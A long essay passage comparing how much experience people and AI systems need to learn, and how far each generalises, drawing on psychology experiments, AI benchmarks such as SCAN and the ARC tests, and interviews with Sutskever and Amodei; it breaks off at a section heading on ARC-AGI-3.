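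Six years later Weirui Ye and colleagues gave their program, EfficientZero, two hours of play per game. Its median score across 26 games was slightly above the human one. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen after each possible move and used those predictions to plan. As it improved, it also went back over its old games and worked out better moves. This planning and review took extra computation, which in effect made up for less play.

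Newer programs have beaten EfficientZero's scores, so the old claim that machines need hundreds of times more practice at Atari games is out of date for this set of 26 games. The set was favourable, though, because earlier researchers had chosen games on which existing programs could already make progress. EfficientZero still did very badly at a few, such as *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare. Its designers also knew which games it would face. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 use unfamiliar games and count actions instead of hours.

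The human figures also need correcting, because people bring prior knowledge to a video game. Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a princess to reach. Players who were given no instructions finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then redrew the game so that one kind of prior knowledge at a time no longer helped. When plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, people took more than twice as long. Other versions hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made each ladder look different. With most of these clues gone at once, people needed more than 20 minutes.

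A reinforcement-learning program did about as well with the blocks as with the original pictures, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for. Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at solving this game. Even in the hardest version, they could still use some of it, such as knowing that games have goals and that arrow keys usually move something. A factor of ten is much less than 460, but the two numbers come from different games, so they can't simply be divided.

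### Prior knowledge, richer experience or more computation

Some of this prior knowledge comes from childhood and some may come from evolution. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have long argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with limits on which grammars to consider. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* defends this view against the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who took the success of language models as proof that a learner doesn't need such limits. The BabyLM results don't support Piantadosi's argument, because the models that succeed were trained on far more language than any child encounters. They don't prove Chomsky right either, because, as Bazin and colleagues point out, the failure of current models does not show that every learner without built-in grammar would fail.

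Whatever evolution gave people has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, or around 750 megabytes. The language model V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like as many facts as a language model holds, but it could have given them a good starting layout for the brain, a few strong expectations about objects and other people, and rules for how to learn.

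LeCun prefers a different explanation, that children learn from much richer data than text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second. This comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text in V4-Pro's training, so by this count children need as much data as machines do.

But most of those bytes are repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes and learns almost nothing. Blind children are stronger evidence against LeCun's argument. They miss nearly all of this data, yet Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that they learn to speak with only modest delays, and even use words like "look" sensibly. Sight can't be what makes children efficient at learning language, though touch, action and conversation might still matter. BabyLM entrants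 have tried adding pictures to the text, but Gul and colleagues report that none of these entries beat the organisers' baseline models. With so few entries, that is weak evidence against the idea that pictures help.

The brain may also do far more computation on each thing it experiences. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. At the central figure, a brain performs around 6 × 10^23 operations in twenty years. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training took about

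6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations.

The model therefore did roughly 15 times as much computation as the person, although it read at least 100,000 times as many words. Carlsmith's range is wide enough that the two amounts of computation could be equal. The comparison is loose because only part of the brain's work involves language, but it suggests that people and machines may differ less in how much computation they do than in how they use it.

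The BabyLM rules limit the number of training words and passes over them but not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. The organisers doubt that entrants use more computation than a child does. EfficientZero and the work on limited pre-training data both show that computation can partly replace experience, but nobody has shown that it can replace enough to match human efficiency. If it could, the gap in experience between machines and people would shrink as computing got cheaper.

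### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding

Sutskever thinks people need less experience than machines mainly because they have a better way of learning. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he accepted that evolution has probably helped a great deal with sight, hearing and movement. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. An inherited talent for vision might explain that.

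Evolution is less likely to explain why people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, because both are too recent for it to have shaped. Sutskever concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period". On this view, people learn efficiently mostly because of some general principle, which researchers could in theory find and use. He regards people as proof that such efficient learning is possible. He says he has opinions about what the principle is but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't assess them.

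The obvious objection is that new skills can reuse old abilities. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading, which is only a few thousand years old, takes over a part of the brain that evolved to recognise objects. Mathematics may similarly build on an older sense of quantity and space. People also designed these subjects to suit themselves. Europeans switched from Roman to Arabic numerals for calculation because the Arabic ones were easier to use, and programmers drop languages they find confusing. After centuries of such changes, it isn't surprising that what remains is fairly easy for people to learn.

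In Dubey's experiment, people became at least ten times slower at a new video game when the researchers removed the familiar objects and visual cues, so most of their speed had come from prior knowledge. Sutskever's reasoning would instead suggest that people learn video games quickly because they are better learners in general, since video games are as recent as programming. Prior knowledge could also explain most of people's speed at learning programming, but nobody has run a similar experiment on it.

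Brain imaging gives Sutskever some support. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people reading computer code and found that the task relied mainly on a brain network used for many kinds of difficult problem, and much less on language areas. So programming does reuse an old ability, but apparently a very general one. If evolution gave people a general ability to work through unfamiliar problems, that ability is close to what Sutskever means by better machine learning.

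People also seem to need much less experience than machines to learn mathematics, but the gap is smaller than the figure for general text suggests. Twelve years of school mathematics at 150 hours a year is 1,800 hours, enough to read about 22 million words at 200 words a minute. DeepSeekMath, a specialised model from 2024, drew on a collection of 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, about 4,000 times as much. However, it could solve around half the problems on a hard competition test, which most school leavers could not.

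Sutskever's argument therefore makes it unlikely that human efficiency comes mainly from a long list of inherited, subject-specific tricks. It doesn't show whether a better learning method or a small set of very useful inherited expectations explains the efficiency, and there may be no sharp line between the two, since evolution produced the learning method too. Sutskever also said that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which could make the learning method harder to copy.

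### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever had one more specific suggestion about what people have. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it gets a score at the end. A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going. It lets the learner react straight away, using the change in the estimate:

learning signal = estimated value after the step − estimated value before it

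Suppose a chess player thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, then carelessly loses a piece and lowers her estimate to 30 per cent. That drop is a signal she can learn from without finishing the game. A programmer who realises after an hour that an approach won't work can learn from that too. Sutskever thinks a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours partly because they can tell at once how badly they are doing, without an examiner to score every turn.

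Sutskever proposes that emotions shape the human value function. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution built emotions into people, and that they work in a wide range of situations because they are simple. They can also mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

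The case fits the idea, but it shows a failure to decide rather than to learn, so it's weak evidence about sample efficiency. If emotions do explain some of people's efficiency, then some of that efficiency comes from evolution, which weakens the argument that people simply have better learning "period". Patel cited DeepSeek's researchers, who had reported that it may be hard to judge a half-finished solution because a wrong idea can still lead to a right one. Sutskever expects neural networks to be able to do this. He also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. So he sees value functions as a way to make training more efficient, and treats weak generalisation as a deeper problem.

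### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that the gap is real. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he called it a puzzle that models train on trillions of words when people never see that many, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He thinks comparing pre-training with a childhood is a mistake, because a language model starts with random parameters, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Pre-training therefore has to do some of what evolution did for people. He places it between evolution and lifetime learning, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning.

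If he is right, the fairer test is how much a trained model can learn from its current input. Amodei says models given a million tokens of context are very good at this. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or what a child hears in two months. One of the best demonstrations used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models in this kind of test learn almost entirely from the example sentences and get little from the grammatical explanations. Gemini's sample efficiency on this task was still close to a person's.

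Patel objected that if models can learn so well as they work, companies should not need to build special training tasks to teach them to use ordinary office software. Amodei replied that the aim is to train models on a broad range of tasks so that they will generalise to tasks nobody trained them on. He said this had happened with pre-training. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and did much better. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it roughly continue the pattern, though it had never seen that list. This answers Patel only if the new training generalises as broadly as pre-training did.

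Amodei's comparison leaves out lasting learning. A person who studied Kalamang would still know some of it a month later, and that retention is part of what people get from experience, whether or not human-level AI needs it.

The comparison also leaves out how much data it takes to become a fast learner. Three-year-olds pick up words quickly after hearing at most 30 or 40 million of them, by Frank's estimate. Models trained on that much text show little in-context learning. Amodei could reply that evolution did the rest of the child's pre-training, but the results had to fit in a genome of 750 megabytes, which contains no words. Pre-training gives a model trillions of words of human explanations, worked examples and translations. When a trained model learns a new task from a few examples, it may be learning as a person does, or its training data may have included something very similar.

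## How far do people and machines carry what they have learned?

Researchers can change a familiar task in a controlled way to test whether a person or machine has learned a general skill or only remembers similar cases. Psychologists have run such tests on people for more than a century, and people do worse than the claim that AI lacks human generalisation implies. They often fail to use what they know when a problem looks different, and practice at one skill rarely improves an unrelated one. Machines can now handle several kinds of change that they could not a few years ago.

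### The general and the tumour

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a puzzle about a doctor who cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force on any one road would set off mines, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once. The solution occurred to 8 per cent of students who read no story and 76 per cent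 of those who read this one and were told it might help. In another version, the general splits his army to put on an impressive parade, and only 49 per cent of the students who read it found the solution.

The hint mattered a lot. In a later experiment, students memorised three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and probably only one of those had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well. Pedone et al. (2001) give similar overall figures for this line of research: about 10 per cent of people find the answer unaided, about 30 per cent after reading the story, and about a further 50 per cent after getting the hint.

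Most people could therefore apply the idea but didn't notice that it was relevant. Superficial changes may make this worse. Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment in which students who had read two similar stories used the idea without a hint. In another, by Spencer and Weisberg, participants didn't do this when a different experimenter gave them the problem in a different ink and typeface. Critics would call a language model brittle if it failed like that.

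Experts seem to be better at applying what they have learned within their own field. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists often used analogies. But they nearly always compared one gene or organism with another, and rarely drew on anything outside biology.

### Practice at one skill

Schools once taught Latin partly because people believed it trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth tested beliefs of this kind in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s until they were much faster. The researchers tested them on marking other words before and after this practice. In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand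 or more guesses, they were much more accurate with rectangles but had improved less with other shapes.

Their skill was uneven even within the shape they had practised. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. One such jump could be chance, but Thorndike and Woodworth found too many for chance to explain. They concluded that practice probably carries over only where two tasks share identical elements.

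When learning one skill improves another, psychologists now call it near transfer if the two are closely related and far transfer if they are only loosely related. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, or 7 to 8 points on an IQ scale. This could be far transfer, but it could also be that clever people are more likely to take up chess.

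*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments that gave children chess lessons, music lessons or exercises in holding information in memory. Music lessons seemed to raise scores on other tests by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03, or about half an IQ point, when that group did another activity. For memory exercises, the two figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. Memory exercises did improve scores on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations. The evidence on chess is thinner because only one of the chess experiments gave the comparison group another activity.

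In 2019 Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled the earlier analyses, which covered both children and adults and included training in music, chess and video games. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, they estimated far transfer at zero. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's later data on music, argues that Sala and Gobet left out near transfer from music lessons but kept it for the comparison activities. The reanalysis finds a significant effect, so music may be an exception.

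School seems to be a clearer exception. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of school raises IQ scores by one to five points. School covers many subjects over many years, whereas most training experiments covered one activity for weeks or months. Researchers still disagree about whether school improves a general ability or many separate skills that IQ tests measure.

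These experiments contradict the idea that people effortlessly carry skills from one subject to another. They are much weaker evidence about how fast people learn. Someone whose chess experience didn't help when starting accountancy could still learn accountancy from a few months of practice. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practice on one task might help people improve faster at a new task even if it didn't make them better at it initially, and that they had not measured this.

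### Judgements of growth and number

People can misjudge how fast things grow, which an intuition for scale should help them avoid. In March 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days. Most imagined that cases had grown in a nearly straight line. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

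The researchers then gave other people the current number of cases, told them it was doubling every three days, and asked for the number 15 days later. In that time the number doubles five times, which multiplies it by 32. Someone who instead adds the starting number every three days gets only six times the starting number. Given the same information, people who worked forward three days at a time gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as people who guessed the final number straight away.

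Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth isn't enough to prevent the mistake. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which between 83 and 91 per cent of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but they underestimated it too. The paper also reports that people did better when told how long the number took to double than when told a daily growth rate.

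People also have trouble with large numbers when they decide what something is worth. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to cover oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is called scope neglect. People with limited budgets needn't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, but it is odd to pay almost the same. Kahneman suggested that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and put a price on that image. Other surveys have found that people will pay more for a larger benefit, though usually not in proportion.

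Fast judgement fails in both cases, and explicit steps help a great deal, at least with growth. People can handle enormous changes of scale largely by using notation, arithmetic and instruments, as engineers and astronomers do every day. A machine that needs to write out its working before it can handle a larger problem is in a similar position.

### When intuition can be trusted

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. Working together, they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

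A fire commander can learn which signs come before a building collapses, and a nurse can learn which babies are about to fall ill. Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but prices already reflect most public information, so there is little left for them to learn. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and infected them himself.

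On this account, expert intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Expertise is therefore uneven. Auditors can be good at judging whether a company's customers will pay but poor at spotting fraud. Experienced firefighters may misjudge a burning skyscraper if the heat shielding on its steel frame is damaged in a way they have never seen. They may feel just as sure as they would at a familiar fire, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition rests on skill.

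Go meets both conditions, which helps explain AlphaGo's success. The conditions also suggest that human intuition is no better than a network's at handling cases that differ in kind from past experience. When people handle such cases well, they probably rely on other abilities, such as noticing that something is wrong and stopping to think.

### The view that people are specialists

The evidence on transfer, growth and expertise gives some support to Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that people are specialists. They think the usual case for human generality is circular, because those who make it list things that people do, such as planning, moving about and understanding what they see, call the list general, and then observe that people can do everything on it. They explain errors like those about growth by saying that many mental shortcuts suited the conditions in which people evolved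 but fail in modern ones. Majumdar adds that people can't do large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, and that their skill with language depends on a familiar environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI developers should embrace specialisation too, with separate systems for unrelated tasks. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. They also point out that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single task.

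The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because it counts every conceivable problem equally, including those in which past examples carry no information about future ones. Human work is far more structured. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and arithmetic works the same way in a bakery and a bank. A single method could exploit those regularities to do well across all human work. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can be the best at one task, but an employer may prefer a general system that does many tasks well enough.

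Although they reject human generality as a standard, Goldfeder and colleagues also want researchers to judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks. Most sceptics say machines lack this ability to learn quickly.

### New sizes and distorted pictures

In 2020 Yena Han and colleagues briefly showed Korean letters to people who could not read Korean, then asked whether a second letter was the same as the first. People could recognise a letter at a very different size after seeing it only once, but they were less good at recognising it in a different part of their field of view.

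The researchers compared these results with those of several neural networks and concluded that, to match people, a network would need built-in channels for different sizes. Engineers can get some of the same benefit by training a network on enlarged and shrunken copies of every picture. Either way, the designer has to know beforehand that size should not matter.

People and machines used to differ much more clearly in how well they recognised distorted pictures. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on photographs of everyday objects with added noise, blur and other distortions. Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on it. But a network trained on pictures covered in random black and white dots failed on pictures with a different kind of random speckle, although people can hardly tell the two kinds apart.

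A year later the group found that networks relied heavily on texture. The researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the figure was 22 per cent.

Those results are now out of date. In 2021 the group tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks, which had trained on many more pictures than the older ones, matched or beat people on most of the sets. By 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. But the best networks in the 2021 study still tended to fail on different pictures than people did, so people may find the networks' failures hard to predict.

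Better scores do not prove that the newer networks generalise better. These networks are trained on web collections that contain drawings, paintings, blurred snapshots and almost everything else, so a test that was out-of-distribution for an older network may resemble a newer one's training data. In work presented in 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed stylised pictures from a large web collection and trained networks only on the remaining natural photographs. The resulting networks did much worse on stylised pictures than networks trained on a normal mixture. A good part of the apparent generalisation had therefore come from training on the same kind of picture.

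People seem to need much less. In 1962 Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported on a child they had raised to the age of 19 months with almost no exposure to pictures. The child could name objects in line drawings straight away. One child is a small sample, but the experiment closely matches the networks' test, because the child had learned from real objects and then had to recognise them in a new style.

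### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who learns the verb "to fax" can immediately understand "fax it twice". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could do this with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands published in 2017. A network had to turn each command into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When the training and test commands were chosen at random, networks got over 99 per cent right. The researchers then trained networks on the command "jump" by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs. On new combinations such as "jump twice", the best network scored about 1 per cent.

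In 2023 Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating the previous circle three times. After 14 examples, people got about 81 per cent of new instructions right, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-4.

The researchers also trained a small network of a standard type on 100,000 miniature languages. Words changed their meanings from one language to the next, so the network had to work out each language from its examples instead of memorising meanings. It scored about 82 per cent and made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. So a new training method was enough to match people on this task, without a new architecture. But the network's skill was narrow, and it failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer answers than it had practised.

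By 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found another way round that problem, using a large language model. They gave 14 examples to a version of GPT-3 and had it break each long SCAN command into shorter ones, then solve them in order. It got 99.7 per cent of the long commands right, compared with 16 per cent when it just wrote out its working in the usual way. The model could already combine the parts, but it needed a procedure to do so reliably. SCAN had been public for years, so it may also have been in the model's training data.

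### Longer problems

A child who understands column addition can add numbers of any length, with enough time and paper. Small language models trained on sums usually fail on numbers longer than those they practised on. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues found that much of this failure came from the models losing track of which digit was in which column. When the researchers marked each digit's position, models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

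The researchers came up with the marker, so one could say they supplied the missing insight. In 2025 Nayoung Lee and colleagues got a similar result with less help. Their model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits, then solved slightly longer sums and trained on those of its own answers that passed some simple checks. By repeating this, it worked up to 100 digits.

The best-known dispute about length began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n discs takes

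2^n − 1 moves,

which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the small puzzles. Beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size they also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems of this kind.

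Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, answered with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. He later said it began as a joke and contained mistakes, but one of its objections was plainly correct. Another of Apple's puzzles, about getting pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers had counted the models as failing these impossible versions.

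Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, which is only partly convincing. At roughly ten tokens a move, the 15-disc solution takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Claude could produce. But the ten-disc solution takes about 10,000, which would have fitted, and Claude was already failing at that size. Lawsen's best evidence was that models could write a short computer program that solved the 15-disc puzzle. They could evidently produce the method, though perhaps from memory, since the puzzle appears in many textbooks.

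In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests under fairer conditions. When the river puzzles all had solutions, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still went wrong at around eight discs when they could answer in stages, so lack of space for the answer could not be the whole explanation.

Much of the collapse could come from small slips. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat an argument of LeCun's that errors build up as a language model produces more text. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance of completing n steps without one is

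(1 − e)^n.

Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of moves right. It would solve the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 88 per cent of the time, but the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023, only 36 per cent of the time. It would almost never solve the 15-disc puzzle. Its success rate would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably slip somewhere too, but the Apple researchers didn't test people. Slips can't explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles, which looks more like stopping early.

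LeCun's formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a model answers each step three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a more elaborate form of voting, asking the model for each move separately, and solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They told the model which strategy to follow, so the experiment shows that a machine can follow a known method for almost any number of steps, but not that it could have found the method itself.

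### Reworded problems and strange alphabets

Changes of wording can also show whether a model has learned a method or a familiar pattern. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In one, a man picks kiwi fruit over three days, and the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. On the altered problems, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and by more than 60 for one small model.

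Suhana Bedi and colleagues reported a medical version in 2025. In 68 multiple-choice questions, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points, while that of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell by 16 and 9 points. Neither group of researchers gave the altered questions to people, who would also find them harder, so the drops do not measure a gap between people and machines. But the smaller drops for the reasoning models suggest that training models to reason makes them less dependent on familiar wording.

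In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (who had helped run the radiation experiments) and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy. They also gave it the radiation problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 usually suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour, but after reading the general's story it proposed the converging rays. This resembles the human result, but the puzzle and its answer are in many psychology textbooks, so a convincing test would need a new pair of stories.

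Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried to rule out familiarity with the alphabet by reordering it. In the usual order, if abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along. Lewis and Mitchell showed people and models reordered alphabets and asked them to use these to solve the same sort of problem. People did about as well as before, while the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

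Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models understood the analogies but were bad at counting places in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it did as well as people. This is a reasonable defence of the models' grasp of analogy, though people easily transfer the skill of counting along a printed row of letters to a new alphabet. The models in this exchange are several generations old, and most of them could not reason at length before answering.

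### Where people still have an advantage

Machines have matched people in at least some controlled tests on distorted pictures, new combinations of known parts, and longer versions of problems with a known method. They did so through wider training, structure built in by a designer, or explicit steps. People also depend on explicit steps, so a machine's use of them is no reason to discount its success.

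Wider training and built-in structure both work best when somebody has foreseen the change, or when the training data happens to include it. People seem to have an advantage when neither is true, as with the child who recognised her first drawings or the volunteers who learned a language from 14 examples. The size of that advantage today is uncertain, because most comparisons used models from before 2025. Tests that use new puzzles, such as the ARC series, measure the advantage more directly.

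People rarely found an old idea that fit a new problem without a hint, so a machine would not need to be very good at this to match them. Part of what looks like human generalisation at work may come from colleagues, teachers and books that supply the hint.

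## What happened on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks?

Most of the experiments so far changed a task the learner already knew. François Chollet's ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests instead measure how quickly people and machines work out tasks that are meant to be new to both. For years these tests were some of the best evidence that machines lack something people have. In September 2026 an AI model caught up with people on the newest ARC test, at least under one set of test conditions.

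### Why a high score can be weak evidence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can improve a system's skill at a fixed task without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or give the system a vast amount of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games and beat the world champions in 2019. Chollet points out that once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The program could not learn from a few days of games as these players did.

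His definition of intelligence therefore compares skill with what it took to acquire. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over the tasks it learns to do well enough, of

difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder the more the test cases differ from what the system has already seen. By this measure, Sutskever's student with 100 hours of programming practice could score much higher than the one with 10,000. A student who had seen an exam paper beforehand would score zero, because there would be nothing left to generalise to.

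Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job. There is no general method for finding that length, so the formula can't be used directly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. They are designed to require little prior knowledge and provide little experience, so that neither can explain a good score.

### The first two tests

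Each puzzle in the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

In one public puzzle, each pair of grids starts with green lines on a black grid, and in the second grid some of the black squares have turned yellow. The rule is to fill whatever the green completely encloses. A solver who guessed that every green shape should be coloured in would be wrong, because a shape with a gap in its outline stays black. Green squares that touch only at their corners still count as a closed wall. Finding the rule takes an idea of inside and outside but no schooling. Chollet limited the puzzles to knowledge of this sort, such as simple geometry and the fact that objects hold together, which psychologists think children have very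 early.

Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024 the record had risen to only about 34 per cent, although developers had made language models more than 10,000 times larger in the meantime. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored nearly 76 per cent, and above 85 per cent with much more computation, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

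Both sides of the debate about timelines can cite this history. As sceptics would expect, more pre-training was not enough for models to do well on the test, while a new method was. But the new method arrived about five years after the test, and it built on the pre-trained models that had been failing.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used puzzles that combine several rules. People spend about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at launch. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

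ARC Prize itself doubts that these scores mean what they would have meant in 2019. Its technical paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. The model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened, deliberately or not. It cites as evidence a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC, and correctly wrote in its working that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta.

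### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of its tasks. This means that enough people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all.

Average human scores are much lower. Solim LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024 and found averages of about 76 per cent on the easier set and 64 per cent on the harder one. ARC Prize (2025) included a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. More than 400 people took part, and their average score was 60 per cent, according to eWeek. Claude Opus 5 therefore scores well above the average test-taker on ARC-AGI-2.

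ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and ten members of the public tried each one. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and sent the other games back to the designers. Six or more people completed many of the games, but a game that eight out of ten people failed could still count as one that humans solve.

The selection also favours people because every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest. This is a sensible way to look for a gap, but it finds the gap where it is widest, so a model's low score does not show how the model compares with people on unfamiliar tasks in general.

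### How ARC-AGI-3 works

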